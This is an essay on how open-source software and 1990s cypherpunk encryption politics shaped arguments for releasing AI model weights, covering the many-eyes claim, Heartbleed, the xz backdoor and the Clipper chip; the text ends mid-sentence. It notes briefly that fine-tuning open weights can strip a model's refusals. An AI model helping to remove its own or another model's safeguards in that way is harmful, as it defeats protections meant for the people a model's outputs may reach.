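# Open-source software and cypherpunk ideas as intellectual roots of AI openness

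## What openness means for software and for AI models

AI openness is the practice of publishing AI models, or parts of them, so that people outside the company that built them can download, run, study and change them. Its supporters take much of their case from older arguments about open-source software, from the 1990s campaign to keep strong encryption legal, and from Silicon Valley's distrust of gatekeepers, meaning companies or governments that decide who may use a technology and for what. A programmer who opens a program gives away something rather different from what an AI company gives away when it opens a model, and how well those precedents apply to AI depends a good deal on that difference.

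### Source code, compiled programs and licences

A programmer writes a program as source code, which is text in a language such as C, with readable names and comments that explain what parts of the code are for. A processor cannot run this text directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into machine code. Customers install the compiled program.

Compiling source code into machine code loses information. For example, a banking program's source code might have a line meaning "if failed attempts exceed five, lock the account". In the compiled program, that line becomes a comparison between two numbers and a jump to another instruction, with no trace of the words "attempts" or "account". Decompilers work backwards from machine code to produce a version that a patient specialist can study, but they usually can't recover the original text. Someone with the source code can change the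 five to three and rebuild the program, while someone with only the compiled copy can do little more than run it.

Copyright reserves the right to copy and change a program to its owner, so people who have the source code still need a licence from the owner to do either. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* sets out the best-known test of a generous licence. It lists four freedoms: to run the program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed copies. It defines source code as "the preferred form of the program for making changes in", so deliberately scrambled code fails the test. The permission must also be irrevocable for any user who keeps to its terms. Some licences add a condition called copyleft, which requires anyone who redistributes the program to give the next user the same freedoms.

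The GNU Project began with *Initial Announcement* (Stallman, 1983), in which Richard Stallman, then a programmer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, promised to write a free replacement for the Unix operating system. He explained that the golden rule obliged him to share any program he liked, and that he could not "in good conscience" sign a software licence or a nondisclosure agreement. He also wrote that he would give the system away free. In a later footnote, he called that wording careless because he had meant freedom, but readers thought he meant price.

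That confusion was a major reason for the rival name. Christine Peterson's *How I coined the term 'open source'* begins in late 1997 with weekly meetings on computer security at the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology and AI think tank she then directed. The people there saw free software as a promising way to make programs more secure, and they were tired of explaining to newcomers that it had nothing to do with cost. After the browser company Netscape announced that it would publish its source code, a small group met in early February 1998 to plan how to use the opportunity. (The Open Source Initiative (2006) dates the meeting to 3 February, Peterson to the 5th.) Peterson's phrase "open source" won, and later that month the programmers Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Initiative to look after it. The Open Source Initiative's *Should we celebrate the anniversary of open source?*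 describes open source as "consciously a marketing programme" for free software.

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) requires an open-source licence to allow modification and redistribution, and does not let it exclude any person, group or field of work. A licence that forbids military use, however well meant, is therefore not open source. Under the annotations, a licence may remind users of export law but may not make compliance with it a condition.

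Free software and open source cover nearly the same programs, but their advocates support them for different reasons, as Richard Stallman explains in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*. Open-source advocates argue that publishing code makes it more powerful and reliable. Stallman points out that a company can sometimes write a powerful, reliable program in secret, and that a purely practical advocate would then have no objection and would ask for a copy. Free-software activists would still refuse it because its users do not control it. Both arguments appear in debates about AI, often from the same speaker. It helps to separate them because evidence that public code has a poor security record would weaken the practical argument but not Stallman's.

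### How training produces weights

An AI model also has source code, but the code specifies very little of what the model can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries, describes how models are usually trained. A model is a network of simple units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. Roughly, a language model in training receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. An algorithm then measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples. Programmers don't write rules for French grammar or chemistry, and they couldn't point to a line of code that contains them.

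This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to respond in a particular way.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, write better medical notes, work better in a minority language, or refuse harmful requests. It costs a tiny fraction of the original training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 to fine-tune its V3 model on reasoning written by another of its models, R1. Anyone with the weights and suitable examples can also use fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals.

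For an AI model, *source code* could mean the training code, which runs the process just described, or the inference code, which runs the finished model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that a developer can publish either one without the other, and without the weights or the training data. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), from a workshop that Mozilla and Columbia University convened, leaves open whether the dataset or the model itself should count as the thing one edits. It gives the example of a developer who learns that some of the training data was fraudulent and has no simple way to remove it from the finished model short of retraining.

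By the GNU Project's test, weights resemble both compiled programs and source code. Like a compiled program, they are the unreadable product of an earlier process. But people who adapt models modify the weights directly, as a programmer modifies source code, and they get useful results without being able to read what they are changing. Licences written for software fit weights badly. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) treats weights as data, better suited to open-data licences than to open-source ones.

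### Hosted, open-weight and fully open models

Most people use AI through a hosted model, which stays on the company's computers. The user sends in text and gets text back, but cannot see the procedure in between, which may involve several models and filters. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight release as one that includes the complete weights, a full account of the model's architecture, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the pieces the model works on), and enough code to run the model on any input. A researcher can then see the probability the model gives to every possible next piece of text, not only the piece it outputs. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, free of restrictions on use, so someone with enough computing power could study how it was made and try to rebuild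 it.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) compares these levels, and the steps between them, with familiar kinds of software. In the table below, an API is an interface through which other programs can send requests to the model.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example | Software counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | A hedge fund's trading algorithms |
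| Hosted | Use the model through one application | Midjourney | Google Docs |
| API | Build the model into other programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Squarespace |
| API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model through the company's service | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Salesforce's development platform |
| Open-weight | Download the model and run it locally | Llama 3 (Meta) | Microsoft Word |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study the training, within licence limits | BLOOM (BigScience) | Unreal Engine |
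| Fully open | Use, study and change everything | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) | Firefox, Linux |

The Word comparison undercuts much of the publicity about open models. Someone who installs Word on a laptop has a working copy and can use it offline, but Microsoft keeps the source code. On this reading, calling Llama 3 "open source" because anyone can download it is like calling Word open source because anyone can install it. Only the bottom row matches what the people who met in 1998 meant by the term.

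The comparison understates how easily open weights can be changed, though. For a few thousand dollars, someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it into something close to a different product, which the owner of a copy of Word cannot do. Open weights are still much harder to read than Linux's source code. The 2026 edition of the review keeps the list of access levels but drops the software column.

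A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone else, and a university that could never afford to train such a model can study its inner workings. Open models are also capable. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

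A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control after release. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, filter answers, ban a user and correct a fault for everyone at once. The UK's AI Security Institute observed in July 2026 that those measures depend on controlling access. A developer therefore cannot apply them everywhere once the weights are public. It can publish a corrected version, but users may keep running the old one. Recalling the weights is not realistic either. Bengio notes that Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, fits on a USB stick. If a hosting website deletes its copy, the others remain. Some developers attach licences that forbid harmful uses, which may deter people who worry about lawsuits but probably nobody else.

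### Kerckhoffs's principle

People who favour publication on security grounds often appeal to a rule from the nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

A door lock illustrates the idea. If the manufacturer publishes complete drawings of the lock, a burglar can study them and take apart the same model, but he still cannot open a particular front door, because the drawings do not show the shape of that household's key. A household that loses its key only has to change the lock cylinder. If the lock depended on a secret design, a single leaked drawing would expose every door fitted with it, and everyone would need a new kind of lock.

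Kerckhoffs asked for designs that would stay secure if published, but he did not ask people to publish them. Cryptographers went further and published their designs because outsiders find weaknesses that designers miss. Kerckhoffs's rule also assumes that one small, replaceable part, the key, stays secret, and it is not obvious which part of an openly released model would correspond to the key.

### The three borrowed ideas

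The many-eyes claim, also called Linus's law after Linux creator Linus Torvalds, is that flaws are found quickly when enough people can inspect the code. Advocates of open AI extend it to models, arguing that thousands of outside researchers with access to the weights will find faults that the developer overlooked.

The cypherpunks, a movement organised around a mailing list from 1992, championed free cryptography. They held that ordinary people should have encryption strong enough to keep out even their own governments, and they believed the way to achieve this was to write the software and spread it. They had some contact with the open-source world. The Linux Documentation Project has an account of the April 1998 open-source summit that lists Phil Zimmermann, author of the encryption program PGP, among the guests.

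Distrust of gatekeepers is the broadest of the three. The GNU Project calls a program "an instrument of unjust power" if its developer controls it and its users do not, even if it works well. The AI version of this argument is that neither a few companies nor the governments that regulate them should decide who can use the most capable models.

All three ideas developed around programs. Anyone with a program's source code can read it and fix mistakes, which may benefit everyone who uses the program. Someone with a model's weights can learn little by reading them, but can use the model to write, translate or search other people's software for exploitable flaws, for any purpose. The difference is not absolute, since an encryption program also works for anyone who has a copy, including criminals. Still, testing the precedents means asking how much of the case for publishing code that others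 can read and repair holds for a model that can also do work for whoever has it.

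## Linux, OpenSSL and OpenBSD: whether public source code is safer

The many-eyes claim is easiest to check in open-source software, where it originated, because projects keep a public history of every change. Researchers can use that history to work out when a flaw entered a program and how long it stayed there. Their findings give the claim some support, but much less than its popularity would suggest.

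### Raymond's argument

Eric Raymond made the claim famous in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay he presented at a Linux conference in May 1997. He wanted to explain why Linux worked. Like most programmers, he had believed that a large program needs a small team that polishes each version for months before releasing it. But in the early 1990s Torvalds sometimes released a new version of the kernel, the core of the operating system, more than once a day, and he treated his users as fellow developers.

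Raymond's *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of the essay, gives two versions of the law. In the formal one, a project with "a large enough beta-tester and co-developer base" can expect that nearly any bug "will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". (Beta testers try out unfinished programs.) The short version is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." A bug that would take the original author weeks to solve may be obvious to a stranger with the right tools or background. Torvalds corrected an earlier wording, saying that in his experience one person usually finds a problem and somebody else understands it, and that finding it is harder.

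The slogan combines three claims: people can read the code, enough of them do, and somebody fixes what they find. An open-source licence guarantees only the first. Raymond expected the other two to follow because volunteers select themselves. Someone who uses a program, cares enough to study it and manages to write a working fix probably has something useful to offer. His evidence was Linux. He argued that if the slogan were false, a system so complicated and worked on by so many people should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs.

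That is decent evidence about crashes but weaker evidence about security, because users may never notice a vulnerability. People will eventually report a bug that corrupts their files, but a missing check that lets a stranger read a server's memory does not interfere with normal use, so thousands of people can run the program for years without finding it. *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?* (Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, 2015) compared 374,686 bugs with 703 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, and found only a weak association between the two. Relative to their size, the files with the most bugs were not the files with the most vulnerabilities. A project can apparently be good at Raymond's kind of debugging and still have poor security.

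### Anderson's symmetry model

Attackers can read public code too. Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, in an ideal world, public code helps attackers and defenders equally.

Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, borrowed a model from engineers who study how software becomes more reliable. Testers find the most obvious bugs first. A bug that causes a failure every ten minutes will probably turn up in the first ten minutes or so, while a bug that causes one every million hours will survive almost any test. If bug *i* has its own failure rate Eᵢ, it remains undetected after t hours of random testing with probability e^(−Eᵢt). Adding up the failure rates of the surviving bugs gives, for a large program and over a wide range of t,

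E ≈ K/t

Here E is the rate at which further searching finds flaws, and K is a constant that is lower the better the code was at the start. Doubling the testing halves the failure rate. Very roughly, a program needs 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures.

Now suppose that publishing the source code makes every flaw λ times easier to find. The testers' t hours then do the work of λt hours, and an attacker without the source would find flaws at a rate of only K/(λt). But the attacker has the source as well and searches λ times as fast:

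λ × K/(λt) = K/t

The λ cancels, so the attacker does just as well as if the program had been closed to everyone. Anderson ran the argument in the other direction, starting with a vendor that hides the source to make flaws harder to find, but the algebra is the same.

For a worked example, take K = 1, 10,000 hours of testing, and λ = 10.

| Who has the source code | What the testing is worth, in hours without source | Average time for an attacker to find a flaw |
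|---|---|---|
| Neither testers nor attackers | 10,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Both | 100,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Testers only | 100,000 | 100,000 hours |
| Attackers only | 10,000 | 1,000 hours |

A software company that keeps its source secret hopes that only testers will have it. Anderson thought this advantage would fade fairly quickly. A few dozen employees may read the code for a year, but tens of thousands of outside testers then try the product without it, and their combined effort soon far exceeds the employees' even if λ is as high as 100. A company whose code is stolen faces the situation where only attackers have the source. Something similar could happen to a project that publishes an old, lightly tested program if only attackers bother to read it.

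Some readers took the result to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, replied with a comparison to auctions. Economists can prove that, under ideal conditions, all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount of money. Yet when European governments auctioned radio spectrum to phone companies, small differences in the rules earned Britain and Denmark huge sums and the Netherlands and Austria very little. The theorem is useful because it shows which conditions to examine. The software result assumes that a program has many independent flaws, that people search for them at random, and that developers fix each one as soon as somebody finds it.

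The model also covers only attacks on the published program. It has no term for people using the program to attack others, as they could with a capable AI model.

### What breaks the symmetry

In practice, developers do not fix flaws immediately. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating system the eighth time customers reported them. Customers are also slow to install fixes, sometimes for good reason, since an update can stop a critical system from working. When he wrote the later paper, most attacks over networks used flaws that already had a fix. Open projects have an additional difficulty because their developers often make a fix in a public repository before they announce the flaw. An attacker who watches the repository can get a head start of weeks or months on users who have not yet installed the fix.

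Attackers and defenders also put in unequal effort. Anderson compares the defenders to a sheriff's men in the Wild West, who have to guard every bank while the bandits gather at one. Volunteers mostly fix the failures that irritate them. Few will spend their evenings on Linux's smartcard drivers, but a hostile government could pay a team to work on them.

He gives an extreme example of a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one flaw, which takes about 1,000 hours to find. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so there is roughly a 999 in 1,000 chance that the attacker's flaw is still there. The same is true of closed programs. But if real software is anything like this, finding and fixing flaws one at a time is a rather hopeless way to defend it, however many people are looking.

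K/t describes the long run, but timing can also favour one side in the short run. If a vendor gives early testers the source code, they find flaws faster, so the first releases look worse and the vendor's staff have many more repairs to make before reliability settles at its old level. Anderson thought a vendor might rationally keep its source closed to avoid this. Timing also matters when an academic publishes a new type of attack, because anyone can search Linux's source for places where it might work, while testing Windows for the same weakness takes much longer.

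One of Anderson's comparisons favours openness. Around 2004, Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so if users count as testers, it should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. It clearly wasn't, and he inferred that Linux started with better code or that its users tested it more effectively. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the number of reported vulnerabilities depends on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws exist.

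### How long flaws last in OpenBSD

Whether fixing flaws is worthwhile depends on whether they ever run out. Eric Rescorla doubted that they do in *Is finding security holes a good idea* (2004). From the public records he studied, he could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a program at a constant rate for years. Of the four operating systems he examined, only one version of Red Hat Linux showed a decline in that rate, and he had reservations about that result.

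In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested whether software becomes more secure with age by studying OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first. If even OpenBSD failed to improve, less careful projects presumably would not either. They collected the 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 from the project's own security page and four public databases. They then traced each one by hand through the source code to the version in which it first appeared. Their data covered fifteen versions, starting with version 2.3.

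Ozment and Schechter found that 87 of the 140 vulnerabilities, or 62%, were already present in version 2.3. At least 61% of the lines in the final version had not changed in seven and a half years, so old code was not noticeably worse than new code. Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. They fitted a statistical model to the reports and estimated that people had found about two thirds of the original vulnerabilities by the end.

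So the flaws did run out, but slowly, with the original vulnerabilities having a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. The true figure is probably higher, because some flaws were still undiscovered and lifetimes were counted from 1998 even for older code. *Is open source security a myth* treats the 2.6 years as an apparent refutation of Raymond. The figure certainly weakens his claim that flaws are found "quickly", but it cannot settle whether open code is safer than closed code, because there is no closed-source version of OpenBSD to compare. Rescorla's estimates of how long it takes people to find half of a set of vulnerabilities ranged from 10 months to 3.5 years, and his data included closed systems such as Windows NT.

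Ozment and Schechter also did not measure how much effort people put into finding flaws, so reports may have fallen partly because skilled people lost interest in old code. But they may have understated OpenBSD's progress, because they gave it no credit for protections that make remaining flaws harder to exploit. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became more secure with age, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

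### How many developers change a file in Linux

In *Secure open source collaboration* (2009), Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams studied the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, a version of Linux that Red Hat sold to businesses. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times more likely to contain a vulnerability than files that fewer had changed. This is evidence against the simple idea that code becomes safer as more people work on it.

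Meneely and Williams had described the data a year earlier in *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities* (2008). They took about 15 months of records from before the release, in which 557 developers had changed 10,454 files. They then traced each vulnerability reported after the release to the files that Red Hat had to repair, which gave them 205 vulnerable files by July 2008.

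The count had risen to 284 by the time of Meneely's dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011). Of the files with nine or more developers, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the rest. However, 90.5% of the kernel's vulnerable files had fewer than nine developers. Meneely and Williams repeated the analysis in 2010, adding the PHP programming language and the network tool Wireshark. In all three projects, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable as other files.

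Important, complicated files attract more developers and probably contain more flaws whoever works on them, so the correlation doesn't show that extra developers cause vulnerabilities. Security researchers may also examine these files more closely. And the study counted people who edited a file, whereas Raymond's "eyeballs" are the people who read and test it. The 2009 results also gave Raymond some support. Files that otherwise separate groups of developers had worked on were more likely to be vulnerable, which Meneely and Williams took as a sign that developers do better when they work together.

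A later study of Chromium comes closer to measuring how many people read the code. Meneely and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities* (2014), examined 159,254 code reviews, in which developers check one another's changes, and 667 vulnerabilities that the reviewers had missed. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed a vulnerability. The first result is hard to interpret because risky code may attract more reviewers. The second fits the view that security depends more on who reviews the code than on how many people do.

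### Heartbleed

Websites use OpenSSL, an open-source library, to encrypt their connections. In April 2014 its developers disclosed a flaw, nicknamed Heartbleed, that had been in released versions for about two years.

OpenSSL had a feature called a heartbeat, which let one computer check that another was still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL lacked the single comparison needed to check that the stated length was true. An attacker could send one letter, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and receive the letter followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the site's private encryption keys.

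The Register (2014) quoted Robin Seggelmann, the programmer responsible for the Heartbleed bug, as saying that the OpenSSL developer who reviewed his code also overlooked the missing check. Few other people had much time to examine the code. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking* counted 11 developers, most of them part-time, and only one full-time employee. The OpenSSL Software Foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus income from some commercial contracts, according to ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014). The engineering magazine acmqueue calculated that the donations would buy about 20 hours a year of a good programmer's time, for more than half a million lines of code. It also called the project's bug tracker "write-only", meaning people could file reports but nobody seemed to read them.

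Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation, still defended the many-eyes adage when he spoke to CACM, a computing magazine, but he said "the key part of that is 'enough eyes'". Visible code doesn't help, he said, if nobody has the time or motivation to look at it. Companies that depended on OpenSSL could all assume that someone else was checking it. This problem is common with anything free, and openness probably made it worse by giving everyone a reason to feel reassured.

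Even so, outsiders found the flaw. Neel Mehta, an engineer at Google, and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon discovered it independently, and ADTmag remarked on how quickly OpenSSL's small team then repaired it. The project received more funding afterward. By the end of 2016 it was making three times as many changes a month, and its developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The number was high mostly because people had finally started looking, so the shorter list before 2014 had never been good evidence that OpenSSL was safe.

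### The xz backdoor

Heartbleed was an accident. Ten years later somebody planted a vulnerability in an open-source project on purpose.

Most Linux systems include XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools that Lasse Collin had maintained for years as an unpaid volunteer. In late 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. By 2023 Jia Tan had permission to publish releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the standard way to log in to remote servers. Nobody has publicly established who used the name.

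The attacker expected people to read the code, so they hid the harmful instructions in compressed files that looked like test data. The script that unpacked them was in the release package but not in the public repository, where developers normally look at changes.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, caught the backdoor by chance. While running speed tests on a development version of Debian Linux, he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to the xz library, found the script that was missing from the repository, and reported the backdoor on a public mailing list on 29 March 2024. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

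Public source code helped here. Freund did not work on xz and needed nobody's permission to investigate it. He could trace a strange delay to instructions that a person can read, which a backdoor in a model's weights would not contain, and other people could confirm his findings within hours. A customer who noticed the same delay in a closed program could have reported it and waited. But nobody found the backdoor through routine reading of the code, and a slightly faster version might have spread much further.

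Openness also helped the attacker, because a stranger could earn a tired volunteer's trust by doing good work. But closed development doesn't rule out planted code. In 2020 attackers inserted a backdoor into updates for SolarWinds' closed network-management software, and customers ran it for months before anyone noticed.

### Independent repair and careful work

Defenders of open source reply that even if few people read public code, it lets users repair a program when its owner won't and discourages programmers from doing careless work.

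The argument about repair is the stronger of the two. Anderson's group had long dealt with security companies that kept quiet about flaws and shipped a fix only when publicity forced them to. Anderson recounts that the researchers once gave a vendor nine months before publishing, and its staff spent the whole period arguing about which department was to blame. Users of an open program can copy the code and change it themselves without first persuading its developers. Within weeks of Heartbleed, OpenBSD's developers had copied OpenSSL, deleted large amounts of code they considered unnecessary, and begun publishing their own version, LibreSSL. Google created another version, BoringSSL.

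Anderson suggests that people write better code when they know others may read and comment on it. In his model's terms, open programs may start with a lower K. He adds that many volunteers are strong graduate students, and that commercial deadlines make even good programmers cut corners. The blog Open Source Security went further in April 2026, arguing that Linus's law had never really held and that fear of embarrassment was the likelier reason why much open-source code was good. As evidence that nobody had been reading the code, it pointed out that language models now find vulnerabilities in practically every project people try them on.

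The claim that public source code is safer is plausible, but little evidence supports it. OpenSSL's code was always public, yet according to acmqueue it was overcomplicated by support for obsolete systems such as 16-bit Windows. The best test would be to follow a program that had split into an open version and a closed one. Anderson asked for such studies in 2002, but large comparisons of any kind remained scarce for years afterwards.

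A closed system's clean record can also be misleading. For about 20 years, banks relied on special processors to protect the PINs that customers type into cash machines. The design seemed secure, but few people outside the payment industry had paid any attention to it. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others soon found many more, and Anderson judged that the attacks had left the technology largely ineffective.

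A fix also helps only if people install it. Someone running an old copy of OpenSSL has a reason to update because their own server is exposed, but someone who wants to misuse an AI model has no such reason to switch to a fixed version.

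## PGP, the Clipper chip and the Bernstein case: the fight over encryption

Open-source developers usually want people to replace old copies of a program, but nobody can make them do it, and the cypherpunks liked that. They published encryption software in the 1990s partly because a government that disliked it could not take it back. They got most of what they wanted, and people who favour releasing AI models often cite their victory. But encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and the courts decided less than popular accounts suggest.

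### The cypherpunk manifestos

Timothy May, Eric Hughes and John Gilmore founded the cypherpunks in 1992. The hacker Jude Milhon came up with the name, a pun on "cipher" and "cyberpunk", the science-fiction genre. *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1992) was the group's most radical text. May wrote it in 1988, handed it out at a cryptography conference that year, and read it aloud at the group's founding meeting.

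May predicted that encrypted networks would soon let people trade and sign contracts without learning each other's legal names. Governments would find it harder to collect taxes, control trade and keep secrets. He expected them to object that drug dealers and tax evaders would use the technology, and he conceded that "many of these concerns will be valid". Anonymous markets could sell stolen material and even assassinations. But he didn't think any of this would stop the technology from spreading.

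May argued that strong encryption was inevitable and would weaken governments and corporations much as printing had weakened the medieval guilds. He did not argue that it was safe to release, and readers who don't share his politics can take only the prediction from his argument.

In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, Hughes (1993) made a milder case. He defined privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". Someone who buys a magazine with cash doesn't have to tell the shop who they are, and Hughes wanted electronic payments to work the same way. He did not expect governments or companies to provide this privacy out of kindness, so individuals would have to build it themselves. Cypherpunks would write the software and let anyone in the world use it for free. Hughes wrote that software "can't be destroyed" and that nobody can shut down a widely dispersed system. He also expected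 laws against cryptography to have limited reach, and Elon University's collection of early internet predictions includes his forecast that cryptography would spread over the whole globe.

Hughes was right that published code is practically impossible to recall, and the same is true of model weights. He welcomed that permanence because he was confident that the software would do more good than harm, but someone less confident about a particular AI model could treat it as a reason to delay release.

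### PGP and the munitions list

Americans could legally encrypt their messages as strongly as they liked, but the government restricted the export of encryption technology. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the government classed encryption as a munition, under the same laws as rocket launchers. Companies needed a State Department licence to sell encrypted products abroad, and programmers needed one to put free encryption software online. The government made clear that it would not license anything it couldn't break. This discouraged companies from building strong encryption into their products at all, since few wanted to maintain one version for Americans and a weaker one for everybody else.

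Phil Zimmermann released PGP, short for Pretty Good Privacy, in 1991. The Senate was then considering a non-binding resolution that manufacturers of secure communications equipment should give the government a way to read users' messages. Zimmermann wanted the public to have good cryptography before anyone could outlaw it, and he gave PGP away so that it would spread. The program gives each user a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that user, and a private key, which decrypts it. Two people who have never met can therefore write to each other securely without first exchanging a secret.

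PGP soon spread abroad, and federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann, which they dropped in early 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's entire source code as a $55 book. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, wrote that it was mostly "boring source code" and that he was publishing it for the sake of civil liberties. Officials were much more reluctant to restrict books than disks. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a later version and rebuilt the program from them, so nobody had to export an electronic copy.

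Exporting PGP's source code in printed books worked because the code fitted on a few thousand pages. The 405 billion weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model would fill 405 million pages at 1,000 numbers a page.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that sat between a telephone's base and its handset and encrypted calls. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip. Officials persuaded AT&T to adopt the chip, partly by promising to buy many of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. In April 1993 the government presented the chip as encryption that companies could use and export freely.

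Clipper used a system called key escrow, in which the government keeps a copy of the keys. Each chip had a permanent "unit key", which the government split into two shares and gave to two separate agencies. For each call, the two devices agreed on a temporary session key. Before a chip would encrypt anything, it sent a 128-bit block with three parts:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the session key, locked with the unit key (80 bits)
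- a checksum, a short number for detecting errors or tampering (16 bits)

The chip then encrypted this block with a "family key" that all the chips shared. Police who had recorded a call could decrypt the block with the family key, take the serial number to the two agencies, combine the agencies' shares into the unit key, and use it to decrypt the session key.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own Bell Labs, wondered what stopped people from using the chip's strong cipher without sending a working block. NSA staff had given him a card with a similar chip and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish whatever he found. He found that the receiving chip would not decrypt until it got a valid block, but could not check most of the block's contents. It lacked the other chip's unit key, so it could not verify the locked session key, and the only check was the checksum. A 16-bit checksum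 has only 65,536 possible values, so a cheater could test random blocks on a chip until one passed. The other device would accept this block, but police who opened it would find nothing useful.

The New York Times (1994) reported on its front page that the flaw would let two people talk in a way that police could not decode, which could make Clipper no more useful to the government than the encryption products already on sale. The newspaper also reported that the flaw would not let an outsider break into anybody's conversation.

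Officials replied in *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, from the US standards agency NIST. They pointed out that the search took 28 minutes by Blaze's own estimate, too long to wait before a phone call. They also argued that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would choose an easier method, such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption. Government researchers had known that people could defeat the feature with enough effort and had accepted this. The reply is a reasonable answer to Blaze but rather damaging to the case for Clipper, because critics had said from the beginning that criminals would use something else.

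AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the system. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end but that Clipper would have failed anyway. The government would have had to protect a growing database of keys that spies and thieves would want. Companies would have had to buy special chips while software was making encryption almost free. The NSA also kept Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, secret until 1998, so customers had to trust a design that hardly anyone outside the government had examined, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the cipher met Kerckhoffs's principle.

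### The 1996 export rules and the length of keys

In November 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export controls. In *Memorandum on Encryption Export Policy*, Clinton (1996) argued that encryption abroad could harm national security and that international criminals could use it to threaten Americans. He ordered officials to treat source code like any other encryption product because it could easily be compiled into object code, and he wanted to control its "functional capacity", not the information it conveyed.

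One objection to the controls was that foreigners could already get strong encryption elsewhere. The accompanying executive order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), kept the controls even for products with foreign equivalents. Clinton added that examining the facts about foreign availability in public or in court would expose classified information. Exporters therefore couldn't win a licence simply by showing that their product's marginal risk was small, meaning that it added little to what people could already do.

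Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), anyone could export a printed book of encryption source code, but exporting the same code on a floppy disk required a licence. The Bureau reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan. Putting code on a website that foreigners could reach also counted as an export. For two years, companies could export products with keys of up to 56 bits only if they promised to work on key recovery, a successor to key escrow, and met agreed milestones every six months.

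The government cared about key length because it determines how long an attacker needs to try every key, a method called brute force. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. DES, the government's own standard cipher, had 56-bit keys. For a 128-bit key the attacker needs

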